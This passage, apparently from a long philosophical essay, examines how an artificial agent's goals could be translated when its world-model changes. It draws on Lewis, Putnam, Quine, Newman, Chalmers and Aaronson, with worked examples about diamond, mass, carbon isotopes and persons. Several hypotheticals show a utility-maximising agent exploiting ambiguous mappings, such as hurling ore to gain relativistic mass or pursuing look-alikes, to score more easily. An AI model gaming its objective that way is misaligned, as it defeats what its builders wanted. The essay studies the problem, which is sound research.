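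Lewis's provisos don't prevent this error. The look-alike is near enough, because it fits the old description exactly, and nothing else fits equally well. Tolerating small mistakes makes real diamond the match only when nothing else fits better.

One could stop counting the old model's mistakes against diamond. In *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, Rivat (2025) proposes judging a term from physics by whether its referent can be specified within the range of conditions where the theory is accurate. The old model of diamond is accurate only over times much shorter than the decay takes. Over such times, real diamond and the look-alike behave the same way, so they would match the old model equally well, and the agent would still not know which one it used to value.

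A defender of description theories can reply that the description was too short. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, allows a term's description to include the causal route by which people came to use it, a view called causal descriptivism. "Beech tree" refers to beeches partly because beeches are the source, in a certain way, of the speaker's uses of the term. If "Gödel" means roughly "the person from whom this use of the name descends", then Gödel fits and Schmidt doesn't. Lewis claims that causal descriptivism works wherever a purely causal theory works, and that even Kripke grudgingly admits this. But Kripke doubts that anyone can state either kind of theory without circularity.

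The diamond agent could use a causal description such as "the kind of stone that was in the box when the programmers taught the word". De Blanc's criterion can't use this information because neither model's matrices contain it, but a log of past readings might contain it. Suppose the agent thinks a training stone was equally likely to be real diamond or the look-alike. If the stone read "hard" for ten further steps, real diamond would have produced that record with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the look-alike with probability 1. The probability that the stone was real diamond then drops to about 0.26. If the stone read "soft" even once, it was certainly real diamond, because the look-alike always reads "hard".

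An agent in this position may well have seen a hard stone turn soft, which would make it give up a model in which diamonds last for ever. The same observation would also show what the agent had been collecting. A search that compares only the two finished models discards that evidence.

The reply's weak point is the phrase "in a certain way". Many things cause a reading of "hard", including the stone, the tester, the current in the tester's wire and the programmer who put the stone in the box. Someone has to specify which of these causes the word refers to.

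### When the concept itself came from a mistake

Sometimes the old concept referred to something that doesn't exist, so nothing in the new model corresponds to it. In a further version of the warmth example, from Arbital's article on rescuing values, the people who value warmth come to believe that heat is a fluid called caloric. They build a moral theory in which warm objects are good because of the caloric in them. Scientists then discover that caloric does not exist.

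A nearest-match rule would have them look for the closest thing in the universe to caloric, which the article suggests might be electricity. They would presumably fill their houses with batteries. Arbital recommends going back a step instead. The good feeling about warmth came first, and caloric was a mistaken explanation of what caused it, so they should drop the explanation and attach the feeling to what warmth really is. The article calls this "rewind and rescue" and also applies it to a believer who thinks that goodness consists in what God wants and then loses faith. The believer could obey the nearest thing to a God, but according to the article, most people would probably find it more appealing to return to the moral feelings they had before the theory.

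The nearest match can also be wrong when the goal is simple and factual. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of a system meant to locate the user's sister when the user has no sister. A nearest-match rule without a threshold might find a cousin instead.

Lewis's proviso rules out the cousin, and electricity too. Electricity comes nowhere near doing what caloric was supposed to do, so "caloric", like "phlogiston", names nothing. But people who valued caloric are then left with a value that has no referent, although they still like warm rooms. Lewis's rule determines what a word names, and was never meant to determine what people should want after they find out that it names nothing.

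A better defence is that electricity was a poor match to begin with. Caloric was supposed to flow from hot things to cold ones and to melt ice. Heat, understood as disordered motion, does both. A rule that gave more weight to what caloric did than to its being a fluid would have chosen heat, with no need to rewind anything. This defence seems right about caloric but is less reassuring about the believer, since the closest match to an all-knowing source of commands could be a head of state or a search engine.

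Rewinding also works only when there is something earlier to go back to. Arbital describes an alien that has an inborn trust in its Hive Queen and then learns that the Queen doesn't know everything. The alien can't return to a time before the trust, so it may have to settle for a Queen who knows a lot. An artificial agent with a handwritten utility function is in much the same position. If its programmers wrote "maximise caloric" because they liked warmth, they can go back to that reason, but the agent's model doesn't contain it, so the agent can't do the same unless someone recorded it.

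But we shouldn't always discard a theory when we discard its ontology. The article's other example is Alice, who believes in private property and is troubled to learn that property consists of atoms. Her belief didn't depend on a mistake about atoms, so she can reasonably carry the whole theory over to the new physics. A program given only the concept to be translated can fail to distinguish caloric from private property, because the difference is in how people came to hold these concepts.

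### When several candidates are equally near

In Newton's physics, a body's mass doesn't change with its speed, and mass times velocity gives momentum. In Einstein's, no single quantity does both. Proper mass, written m₀, stays the same at every speed. Relativistic mass is the quantity that gives momentum when multiplied by velocity v, and it equals

m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the philosopher Hartry Field's conclusion from 1973 that "mass", as Newtonians used it, did not determinately refer to either quantity and partially referred to both.

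At everyday speeds this hardly matters. For a body moving as fast as the Earth goes round the Sun, the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion. But suppose Newtonian programmers built an agent to accumulate as much mass of ore as possible. A tonne of ore travelling at 60% of the speed of light has a proper mass of 1 tonne and a relativistic mass of 1.25 tonnes. Under one mapping, speeding up the ore achieves nothing. Under the other, it is an alternative to mining. An agent that splits the difference credits itself with 1.125 tonnes, so it still has a reason to hurl its ore about. (Digging is much cheaper, which is the only thing keeping this agent sensible.)

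Pärnpuu considers this kind of change the hardest form of the problem, because neither logical analysis nor more data from the environment settles how to reinterpret "mass". Thomas Kuhn, whom *Meaning spaces* quotes, went further and argued that the laws physicists derive from Einstein's theory for low speeds look like Newton's laws but are not the same laws. If the reference of "mass" changed between the two theories, neither candidate is simply the old quantity. Most physicists today use "mass" for proper mass, but this later convention doesn't show what the earlier programmers wanted.

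Lewis changed his mind about terms with two equally near realisations. In both early papers, such a term names nothing, because Lewis saw no non-arbitrary way to choose between the two. He thought it reasonable to hope that the problem would not arise for good theories. By 1984, he held that the term refers equally to both candidates, as in Field's example of "mass", and he called the indeterminacy moderate because the candidates have so much in common. If an agent's goal depended on such a term, the agent would lose the goal under the early view but keep a partly undecided one under the later view.

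Carbon-14, from the diamond example, is a more practical case. The old word "carbon" could cover every nucleus with six protons, or only those that also have the usual six neutrons. Carbon-14 counts as carbon only under the wider reading. The same is true of carbon-13, which has seven neutrons and is far more common, making up about 1.1% of natural carbon.

On the narrow reading, an atom in a diamond counts only if it and its four neighbours all have six neutrons, which happens with probability 0.989⁵, or about 0.946. An ordinary diamond loses about 5% of its value as a result. The agent therefore has a reason to spend money removing heavy carbon from its raw material, though none of its builders asked for this.

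Whether the two readings tie depends on what else was in the old model. If it described only how carbon bonds, both fit well. If it also included early atomic theory's claim that all atoms of an element weigh the same, the narrow reading fits better. But when chemists learned about isotopes, they kept the wide reading and went on calling carbon-14 carbon. So a longer description can break a tie in favour of the reading that people would reject. Lewis noticed that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realisations but more likely to have none. When programmers add a detail to tell two candidates apart, they may get that detail wrong.

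Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this normally does no harm because it doesn't make their reference indeterminate. In the special cases where it does, people need to refine the term. This is a fair account of how scientists behave, but imprecision is riskier for an agent that maximises a utility function, because the agent will seek out situations where the candidates differ if it can score more easily there. Refining "carbon" for such an agent also means deciding how much carbon-13 is worth, which a structural comparison of the models can't settle. Checking for close rivals could at least help the agent recognise when to ask somebody.

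### When similarity depends on who is measuring

So far "nearest" has meant nearest by some given measure. The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that similarity means much until someone has chosen a measure. *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (Goodman, 1972) considers the proposal that things are more alike the more properties they share. If a property is just a class of things, any two things share the same number of properties. A universe of n things has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty classes, and any two things both belong to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them. For example, a universe containing only a diamond, a piece of moissanite and a lump of graphite has seven such classes. Each pair shares two of them, the class of just those two and the class of all three. By this count, the diamond is exactly as similar to the graphite as to the moissanite, and adding more things to the universe doesn't change that.

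Ranking matches requires treating some properties as more important than others, and Goodman argues that their importance changes with the context and people's interests. In Goodman's example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with a drop of red vegetable dye. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should pair the first with the third. Similarly, a jeweller who goes by appearance will find moissanite most like diamond, while a chemist who goes by composition will choose graphite, and neither is mistaken.

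Every automatic matching rule involves a choice about how much each mismatch counts, even if its designer didn't think about it. De Blanc's criterion adds up the mismatches over all states and actions with equal weight, so a rare state counts as much as a common one. It ignores any property that affects no transition or reading.

Similarity can still be useful despite Goodman's argument. Every two things share the same number of properties only if every class counts as a property, including the class of one particular diamond and one particular lump of graphite. Once a context fixes which features matter and how much, one can define similarity precisely, as psychologists have done. Goodman grants that similarity is clear enough in everyday settings, where people understand the context, but the context then determines what counts as similar. If the diamond agent's builders specify that a stone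 must resemble diamond in consisting of carbon bound in a certain way, the word "resemble" adds nothing because they have already specified the composition and bonding they want.

A designer who demands a match on every observable feature could still pick the wrong thing. The best-known argument for this is in Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973), which imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is not H₂O but a compound abbreviated XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell the two liquids apart. In 1750, when nobody knew their chemistry, an Earth speaker called Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about what each called "water". Putnam argues that Oscar's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ, because each word applied to whatever was the same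 liquid as the local samples.

An agent built on Earth in 1750 to collect water would have represented water as a list of surface features. After it learned chemistry, H₂O and XYZ would both match the list perfectly. If XYZ were easier to obtain, the agent would collect XYZ.

For many purposes, such as drinking, a liquid that does everything water does must be good enough. But Putnam mentions that most people who wear a gold wedding ring care that it really is gold and doesn't just look like it. The same is presumably true of some people who buy diamonds, and the surface features alone don't show which buyers care.

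A defender of descriptions can also put the speaker's surroundings into the description. Lewis allows a term's theory to include claims such as "water is abundant on this planet." Oscar's description then fits only H₂O, and his counterpart's fits only XYZ. The diamond agent could likewise look for stones of the same kind as those in its training box, which would exclude moissanite however well it sparkled.

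This is the most promising repair, and it needs reliable samples and a relation of sameness. According to Putnam, a few bad samples need not spoil the definition, since it assumes only that the liquid in the glass is the same as most of what people have called water. If someone has pointed at a glass of gin by mistake, the definition lapses and some fallback has to replace it. Sameness is harder to establish, because Putnam treats "same liquid" as a theoretical relation, and finding out whether it holds may take any amount of scientific work.

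Lewis adds that some kinds are more natural than others and so better suited to be what a word refers to. This could narrow the choice, but it may not leave only one kind. A stone from the training box is enough to rule out moissanite, but not to settle whether a carbon-14 diamond is the right kind of thing. Such a diamond is made of the same element as the sample but a different isotope, and examining the sample more closely won't reveal whether the programmers cared about the element or the isotope.

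## Can structure alone settle what a concept refers to?

The models in the earlier examples were tiny, but even a model as detailed as modern science may leave more than one candidate for a concept. Three arguments, from the mathematician Max Newman and the philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, give reason to doubt that more detail would rule out the others. They apply to theories of any size, and each gives a way to assign different referents to a whole theory at once without changing its structure.

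### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we know what our own perceptions are like but know only the structure of everything outside them. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied by asking what it takes for two things to have the same structure. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between two dots whenever those two people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

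Suppose all we know about the unperceived world is that some unknown relation gives it a structure W. Newman objected that any collection with the right number of members has structure W under some relation, so we have learned only how many things there are.

The proof carries a relation across a one-to-one map. Let A be a set of things that has structure W under a relation R. Let B be any other set with equally many members, and let f be a one-to-one map from A to B. Define a relation S on B by the rule

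f(x) bears S to f(y) exactly when x bears R to y.

Then B has structure W under S. The proof uses no fact about B except its size.

For example, diamond scratches glass and chalk, and glass scratches chalk. Let f send diamond to a cork, glass to a coin and chalk to a walnut. The rule then makes S hold from the cork to the coin and the walnut, and from the coin to the walnut. Under S, these three objects have the same structure that diamond, glass and chalk have under scratching. A cork can't scratch a coin, but the claim was only that some relation has this structure. There are five other ways to pair up the objects, and each gives another relation that does equally well.

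One could object that S is just a list of pairs and not a real relation. Newman replies that real relations are also too easy to find. If the cork happens to weigh less than the coin, and the coin less than the walnut, then "weighs less than" is a real relation that matches S. Newman's own example is the relation of having names from different alphabets, which one can arrange to fit any structure. The objector then has to say that such relations are real but unimportant. Newman thinks that nobody can rank relations by importance knowing only which things each one connects, and he finds it absurd to treat importance as a basic, unanalysable feature of the world.

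Russell wrote back that Newman had shown his claim to be "either false or trivial". Demopoulos and Friedman reprint much of the letter in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed text is missing a crucial "not", so it may be unwise to rely heavily on its exact wording. Russell added that he had never really meant that we know only structure. He had assumed that unperceived events could overlap with perceptions in space and time, and that we can perceive what this kind of overlap is. Newman had suggested much the same repair, admitting direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as causal proximity.

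### Quine's proxy functions

Quine kept all of a theory's words and changed what they refer to. His tool was a proxy function, a one-to-one map f that assigns each thing a stand-in. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, works through a small case in which f sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon, the Moon to London, and everything else to itself. The reinterpretation of "London is foggy" takes three steps:

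1. "London" now refers to f(London), which is Everest.
2. "Is foggy" is now true of a thing exactly when the thing that f sends to it is foggy.
3. "London is foggy" is therefore true exactly when the thing that f sends to Everest is foggy. That thing is London, so the sentence is true on the same days as before.

The same treatment works for every name, predicate and relation in the language. People still accept the same sentences in the same circumstances, and the same sentences still follow from one another. Quine holds that these are the only two kinds of evidence about what words refer to, so on his view no evidence favours London over Everest. He summarises the point as "Save the structure and you save all" (quoted in Kemp 2017, *Is Everything a Set?*).

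Reynolds argues that this reinterpretation does not preserve all the evidence for a sentence. Suppose f maps London to Everest, and we learned that Everest had never existed. We would still accept "London is foggy" when we saw the fog, but we would stop accepting "f(London) is the stand-in of something foggy", because we would think that "f(London)" referred to nothing. A defender of Quine could redefine f so that London stands in for itself if there is no Everest. Reynolds replies that the sentence about f(London) would still support inferences that "London is foggy" doesn't, such as that something is f(London).

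This is a good objection to the claim that the two sentences are equally good translations. But Reynolds concedes that the mismatch in inferences doesn't show anything wrong with the new assignment of referents itself, only that Quine's way of arriving at it fails. Król and Lubacz go further, arguing that the proxy-function argument has significant formal flaws even if one asks only what a word refers to relative to a background theory.

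Quine was untroubled by his conclusion and went on believing in sticks, stones and people. Kemp observes that Quine did not seriously consider whether reference might depend on anything besides the truth of sentences, such as what causes people to use a word.

### Putnam's cats and cherries

Putnam (1981) thought that resemblance could not fix reference. In *Reason, truth and history*, he describes an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not depicted Churchill, but the printed name "Winston Churchill" does refer to him, even though it looks nothing like him.

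Putnam then argues that even knowing whether each sentence is true or false in every possible situation is not enough to settle what its words refer to. He takes the sentence "a cat is on a mat" and gives "cat" and "mat" new meanings that depend on the situation, while keeping the usual meaning of "on".

| Situation | "Cat" refers to | "Mat" refers to | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
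| a cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| no cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

The three rows cover every possibility. The sentence is true in exactly the situations where it was true before. It is false in the rest because cherries don't sit on quarks. In the real world there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, so under this interpretation "cat" refers to cherries.

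The general proof reshuffles all the things in each possible world and changes the meaning of every word to match. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* illustrates this with three words, "Nana", "cat" and "electron", and five things. Whether "Nana is a cat" or "no cats are electrons" is true depends only on which things belong to which sets. If we move the five things around and let the sets move with them, those relationships don't change. There are 5! = 120 ways to do this.

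Putnam was arguing against what he called metaphysical realism, which, according to *Realism and Reason*, is the view that the world is independent of our representations and that we might be unable to represent it correctly at all. He replied that even a theory that passed every test would be true under some interpretation, and that the realist could not say why that interpretation was the wrong one. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that this argument parallels Newman's. In both, one takes a structure that fits the theory and copies it onto the world through an arbitrary one-to-one map.

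### What happens if observations are held fixed?

The obvious reply is that some words, such as "sparkles", are not open to reinterpretation, because we can check whether a stone sparkles. So we might fix what the words for observable things refer to and let the theory's structure settle what the others refer to.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already devised a way to write a theory without its theoretical terms. A Ramsey sentence keeps the observational words and replaces the theoretical ones with variables, so that it begins "there are some relations such that…". It states only that something makes the theory true, whereas Lewis's definitions refer to the one thing that does.

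Demopoulos and Friedman argue that Newman's objection applies again, almost unchanged. They say that if a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observations is true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, as long as the world contains enough things. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, corrects this by adding that the theory must have a model whose observable part matches the observable world exactly. Ketland then proves that the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has such a model with the right number of unobserved things.

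An invented theory shows why. Three stones each contain their own invisible grain, and a stone sparkles exactly when its grain is active. Two stones sparkle. The Ramsey sentence keeps "stone" and "sparkles" but replaces "contains" and "active" with variables. Any three unobserved things make it true, including three specks of dust in another galaxy. We can pair each speck with a stone, let "contains" mean this pairing, and let "active" apply to the two specks whose stones sparkle.

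So the observations fix only the observable part and the size of the rest. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) concludes that someone who believes only a theory's Ramsey sentence believes little more than that the theory fits the observations. A later reply to Ketland, *Some Model-Theoretic Remarks on the Ramsey Sentence*, argues that with some adjustments the approach can still be a middle position between believing the theory and merely using it, though "structuralism" is probably not a good name for the result.

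The specks of dust qualified because "contains" was one of the words that lost its meaning. Ketland chose to replace words for relations between observed and unobserved things, and reports finding no explicit discussion of whether one should. If "contains" had kept its ordinary meaning, dust in another galaxy would not have qualified.

### Causal links and "just more theory"

Most people would say that "cat" refers to cats and not cherries because we were looking at cats when we learned the word. Putnam replies that "causes" is also a word, and a reshuffling can change its meaning along with the others. Under the new interpretation, "cats cause us to say 'cat'" is still true, but it now means that cherries stand in some other relation to our speech. The causal account of reference is, in his phrase, just more theory, and adding it doesn't rule out any of the reshuffled interpretations.

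Lewis replies that this mistakes what the account requires. Cats must actually cause our uses of "cat", and it isn't enough for the sentence stating that requirement to come out true on some interpretation. Lewis grants that this reply won't win the debate, because a challenger can always ask what its words refer to, but points out that a sceptic who can't be argued down may still be wrong. Reynolds makes the related complaint that someone who meets an objection by reinterpreting its words is no longer giving us a reason to accept reinterpretation in the first place.

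Lewis seems right about this. He also traces the error to the assumption that a description can introduce all of a language's words at once. The detective's story from the previous section could introduce X, Y and Z because the listeners already knew what an attic and a lead pipe were. If every word in the story were new, almost any three things would fit it.

The difference between stating a constraint and obeying one is quite concrete for a machine. Suppose a programmer adds a line to the agent's model: "diamond is whatever caused these readings". When the model is replaced, the line needs translating like any other, and a bad mapping can send "caused" to the wrong relation. The actual chain of events from the stone to the sensor isn't a line in the model, so no mapping can reinterpret it. (Whether a designer can make a goal depend on that chain is a separate engineering question.)

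### Are some referents more natural than others?

For the extra constraint, Lewis preferred eligibility to causation. He held that the world itself makes some things more eligible to be referred to than others. Most collections of things are miscellaneous, such as the one made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He managed to refer to that collection, but it took some effort. Cats are a much better candidate, and the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge, are better still. The shorter a candidate's definition in terms of the fundamental properties, the more eligible it is. The right interpretation strikes the best balance between making our theory true and giving our words eligible referents.

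This explains what is wrong with Putnam's reshuffling, but the problem shows up in words other than "cat", since cherries are about as natural a class as cats. If each cat trades places with a particular cherry, "asleep" has to apply to exactly those cherries whose partners are sleeping cats. Botanists would not group cherries that way, and the class has no short definition.

But naturalness can't help with the diamond-or-glass box. The swapped map uses the same two referents as the correct map, so their total eligibility is the same. Lewis's constraint penalises a reshuffling for its effect on the rest of the vocabulary, and an automorphism like this swap has no such effect.

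Scholars disagree about how much of this Lewis intended. On the usual reading, naturalness is central to his theory of meaning. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks its role is much smaller, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* defends a position between the two. *Lewis on magnetism* argues that the paradox Lewis was answering concerned whole sentences. Putnam had claimed that our total theory could not be false, and naturalness was supposed to make false some sentences of the theory that would otherwise have been true. If that is right, we should be careful about using Lewis's proposal as a ready-made rule for choosing a single concept's referent.

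Other critics doubt the idea itself. *access to reference magnets bitter pill* (2017) takes seriously a challenge from the philosophers Tim Button and Jared Warren. Even if nature has joints, how could we have learned where they are well enough to know that exactly one lies near our use of a word? The challenge resembles Newman's complaint about importance. Rudolf Carnap responded to a similar difficulty in the 1920s by treating the "natural" relations as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman, siding with Newman, call this absurd.

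Lewis has a partial defence, because on his view physicists discover which properties are natural, and speakers don't need to know them. A word could then refer to a natural kind before anybody knew what the kind was. This defence is less useful to an agent that has to choose a mapping now. The agent can measure how long a definition is in its new ontology, but that length depends on which terms are basic, and the agent may not know whether its own basic terms correspond to natural properties. The things people value may not correspond to natural properties either. Money, for instance, would need a very long definition in terms of charge and mass.

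### What carries over to an agent

An agent that uses de Blanc's method is in a better position than Russell was. Newman could pick any one-to-one map and then define a relation to suit it. The agent can't do this, because the transition and sensor probabilities already fix the relations in its new model. Those relations also mean the same thing in both models. "Gives this reading" connects hidden states to something observable, and "leads to this state after this action" is close to the directly known causal relation that Newman said Russell needed.

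Suppose a box can hold diamond, glass, graphite or chalk. A camera reads "clear" for diamond and glass, "dark" for graphite and "white" for chalk. The agent can wait, which changes nothing, or turn on a furnace, which converts diamond to graphite and leaves the other materials unchanged. The new model describes the same four materials in terms of nuclei.

| What the two models must agree on | One-to-one maps that fit |
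|---|---|
| the number of states | 24 |
| the number of states and the reading each gives | 2 |
| all of this and the effect of the furnace | 1 |

Newman's theorist is limited to the top row. Ketland's is too, because replacing "gives this reading" with a variable would let any hidden state be responsible for any reading. The agent can reach the bottom row, and the furnace helps it as much as a better camera would.

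Some distinctions can't be settled even in the bottom row. Two kinds of diamond might give the same readings whatever the agent did, and the models might still treat them differently. For example, in the old model, one kind might slowly settle into a second form, which also reads "clear" and turns dark in the furnace. A structural search would use this detail to tell the two kinds apart, but no reading ever supported it, so the match would rest on a guess built into the old model. The agent also loses its advantage if the mapping may assign an old concept to any arbitrary set of new states, chosen afresh at each moment. Putnam used this freedom to argue that a rock runs every program.

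Quine's kind of reinterpretation is harmless by comparison. If an outsider decides that every symbol in the agent's model refers to a stand-in, the agent still computes the same plans, and its furnace still heats whatever is really in the box. The swapped map is dangerous because it moves the utility without changing the new model's predictions, so the agent's plans change.

None of the three arguments shows that all the available mappings are equally good. Newman took it for granted that we discover facts about the world's structure, such as whether matter consists of atoms, and concluded that we must know more than structure. Demopoulos and Friedman draw a similarly cautious conclusion, that Russell's account of reference and its successors are not quite right. The existence of a mapping is a very weak reason to use it. There are about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ one-to-one maps between two models with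 1,000 states each, and nearly all of them would give terrible predictions if the agent used them to translate one model's forecasts into the other's. An arbitrary one would also take about 8,500 bits to write down. A preference for accurate and concise mappings would eliminate almost all of these, but not the swapped map for the diamond-or-glass box, which is as accurate and concise as the correct one.

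## Could a value for persons end up attached to mere patterns?

A value for persons is harder to translate than a value for diamond. Most people learned to care about others while treating persons as basic things in the world, but a model written in terms of particles or computations has no entry for persons. People can put off deciding which movements of particles constitute pain, as Wei Dai observed, but an automatic rule has to determine, for every arrangement of matter in the new model, whether somebody there is in pain.

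Some of these arrangements have no counterpart in the old ontology. If a person is an indivisible soul, brain damage can't turn a kind person into a cruel one, and a machine that transports a traveller is entirely different from one that destroys the traveller and builds a copy from a scan. In a model made of particles, brain damage can have that effect, and the two machines may do the same thing.

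### Who counts once a person has parts?

Chimpanzees, which Arbital's article compares to carbon-14, are a hard case for any rule that translates "person". A chimpanzee's brain is built much like a human's but has a smaller frontal cortex. Chimpanzees have empathy and can plan, but lack recursive language, in which one sentence can contain another. People who agree on these facts could still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. A rule that defines "person" by brain regions and abilities settles this question, even if its designer never thought about it.

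Suppose a rule scores each creature on four features: a human-like brain layout, empathy, planning and recursive language. A chimpanzee has three of the four and scores 0.75. An agent that adds up the scores will treat four chimpanzees as equal to three adult humans, although nobody chose that ratio. If the rule instead requires all four features, chimpanzees count for nothing. Newborn babies can't yet plan or speak, so they score at most 0.5 under the first version, less than a chimpanzee, and count for nothing under the second. A programmer who noticed this might give credit for abilities that will develop later, but that would commit the agent to a position on embryos.

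A list of features is a crude description of a mind. Functionalists hold that something is a mental state because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes us cry out and pull away. On this view, a person is anything with the right organisation, so a search for matching structure would be a search for the right thing. But it is hard to say when an object has a given organisation.

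### A rock in pain

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and then tries to answer it.

Putnam's example has two states, but the method works equally well with three. Suppose a machine cycles from calm to pain to relief and back to calm, changing state once a minute. From 12:00 to 12:06, radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings constantly disturb it, so its exact physical condition never repeats. We can call the set of all conditions the rock passes through in the first minute s₁, the set for the second minute s₂, and so on.

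| Minute beginning | Condition of the rock | State assigned by the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | calm |
| 12:01 | s₂ | pain |
| 12:02 | s₃ | relief |
| 12:03 | s₄ | calm |
| 12:04 | s₅ | pain |
| 12:05 | s₆ | relief |

Under this mapping, "pain" means "s₂ or s₅". Each time the rock is in one of these conditions, it moves on to s₃ or s₆, which count as relief, so it follows the machine's rule. The method used only one fact about the rock, that its condition never repeats. With different labels, the same rock would count as calm for all six minutes.

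In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) makes a similar claim about the wall behind his back. He says the wall is running Wordstar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, it is also running any program that the brain runs. As with Newman's relations, anyone who can choose the pattern afterwards will find one that fits.

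Such mappings would stop a value for persons from guiding action. If all of them count, every rock contains every possible person in every possible mood, so nothing the agent does makes any difference. If the agent may choose one, it can choose labels under which the persons in all rocks are calm, and then it has no reason to help anybody.

### What must a mapping respect?

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping describes only what happened on one occasion. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:02, it might have entered a condition that isn't in the table. To implement the machine, the rock would have to go from pain to relief however it came to be in pain, and in a wide range of surroundings. The mapping must also cover states the machine never entered. If the machine had a fourth state, panic, which it didn't enter during those six minutes, Putnam's method would not match panic to any condition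 of the rock. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s₂ or s₅" isn't a natural state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states.

Chalmers then shows how to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock, perhaps in its radioactive decay, and a "dial", which is anything that stays in the position someone sets. Clock readings with the dial at 1 can represent a run that starts from calm, and readings with the dial at 2 a run that starts from panic. Every transition is now reliable, including those that never happen. Chalmers accepts that such a rock implements every automaton that takes no input. He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, since a wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person without being a person.

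So let the machine take an input, such as a painkiller that takes it straight from pain to calm. Pouring painkiller on the rock doesn't affect its clock, so the mapping fails. But suppose the rock also acquires a scratch every minute, long if it received a dose and short if it didn't. The scratches record every input so far, so a mapping can use them to assign the rock the feeling the machine would have after those doses. If the machine represents a stoic who never shows any feeling, the rock's behaviour matches the machine's too.

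Chalmers finds results of this kind counterintuitive, but admits that they follow from his definition of an automaton with inputs and outputs. He therefore also requires a mapping to match each part of the machine to a separate region of the object, with the regions affecting one another as the parts do. A brain, for example, has billions of neurons that each have their own state and affect one another, so its state isn't a single item on a list.

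This rules out the scratches. Suppose the machine has three parts and each region of the rock keeps its own record. If part one depends on part two, then changing region two should change what region one does next, but region one's record has no information about region two. To fix this, every region would have to copy the records of all three at every step, so the records would triple in length each time. After 100 steps they would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long as at the start, which is more than any rock could hold.

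Chalmers leaves several matters open. An impossibly large object that did have room would still satisfy the definition, although he thinks it shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't work out what this means. The demand for separate regions may also be too strict, because ordinary computers move a variable's value around in memory, but dropping it would bring back the trivial mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a proof that a similar triviality returns for neural networks if nothing limits the choice of mapping, even with causal conditions in place.

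Some philosophers doubt that what would have happened can matter at all. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* argues this against Chalmers, who himself mentions a related argument by Tim Maudlin. If a connection in someone's brain is inactive now and would have mattered only if something else had happened, cutting it changes nothing that actually occurs in the brain. It is therefore hard to believe that the cut could end the person's experience. This is a serious problem for a theory of momentary experience, but less of one for a value about persons, because much of what people value in someone is that they can be surprised, consoled or persuaded, which depends on how they would respond.

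Chalmers's conditions answer the argument about the wall, because the wall's molecules almost certainly don't have the required causal organisation. Searle had already granted that a tighter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall. His deeper claim was that nothing is a 0 or a 1 until someone treats it as one. Chalmers replies that people may choose which description of an object to use, but whether the object fits it is a matter of fact.

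Chalmers seems right about this, but fitting the description may not be enough to identify pain. In the three-state machine, moving every label one place along the circle gives another mapping that fits perfectly, so a real device built to run the machine would have three equally good mappings, each putting the pain in a different minute. The painkiller would break the tie if it affected only one of the states. A human brain has far more structure, so such ties may be rare, but an agent that models people crudely could still confuse their pain with their relief.

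### When the mapping does all the work

Another way to exclude the rock is to ask how much computation the mapping itself requires. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies this test to a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. Each of the waterfall's starting conditions leads to a different final condition. The waterfall plays well if we label each starting condition with a chess position and the resulting final condition with a good move from that position.

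But to choose a move with the waterfall, someone would have to translate the position on the board into a starting condition and the final condition back into a move. They would already need to know the good moves to choose the right labels. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall could be replaced by one that plays equally well without it, using about as much time and memory, so the waterfall would contribute nothing to the chess.

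This test has a precedent in computer science, where researchers often show that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating the second into the first. The translation has to use less computing power than the problems require. Otherwise, the translator could solve the original problem without using the other one, and the translation wouldn't show which is harder.

The rock fails the same test. To find out what it is "feeling" at 12:40, we count 41 minutes, divide by three, get a remainder of 2 and conclude that it is in pain. We do all the machine's work ourselves and use the rock only as a clock. If the machine were a detailed simulation of a brain, someone would have to run the whole simulation to write the labels, and any pain would more plausibly be in the computer that ran it than in the rock. The scratched rock also fails, because the scratches only record the doses, and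 whoever reads them has to work out the feelings.

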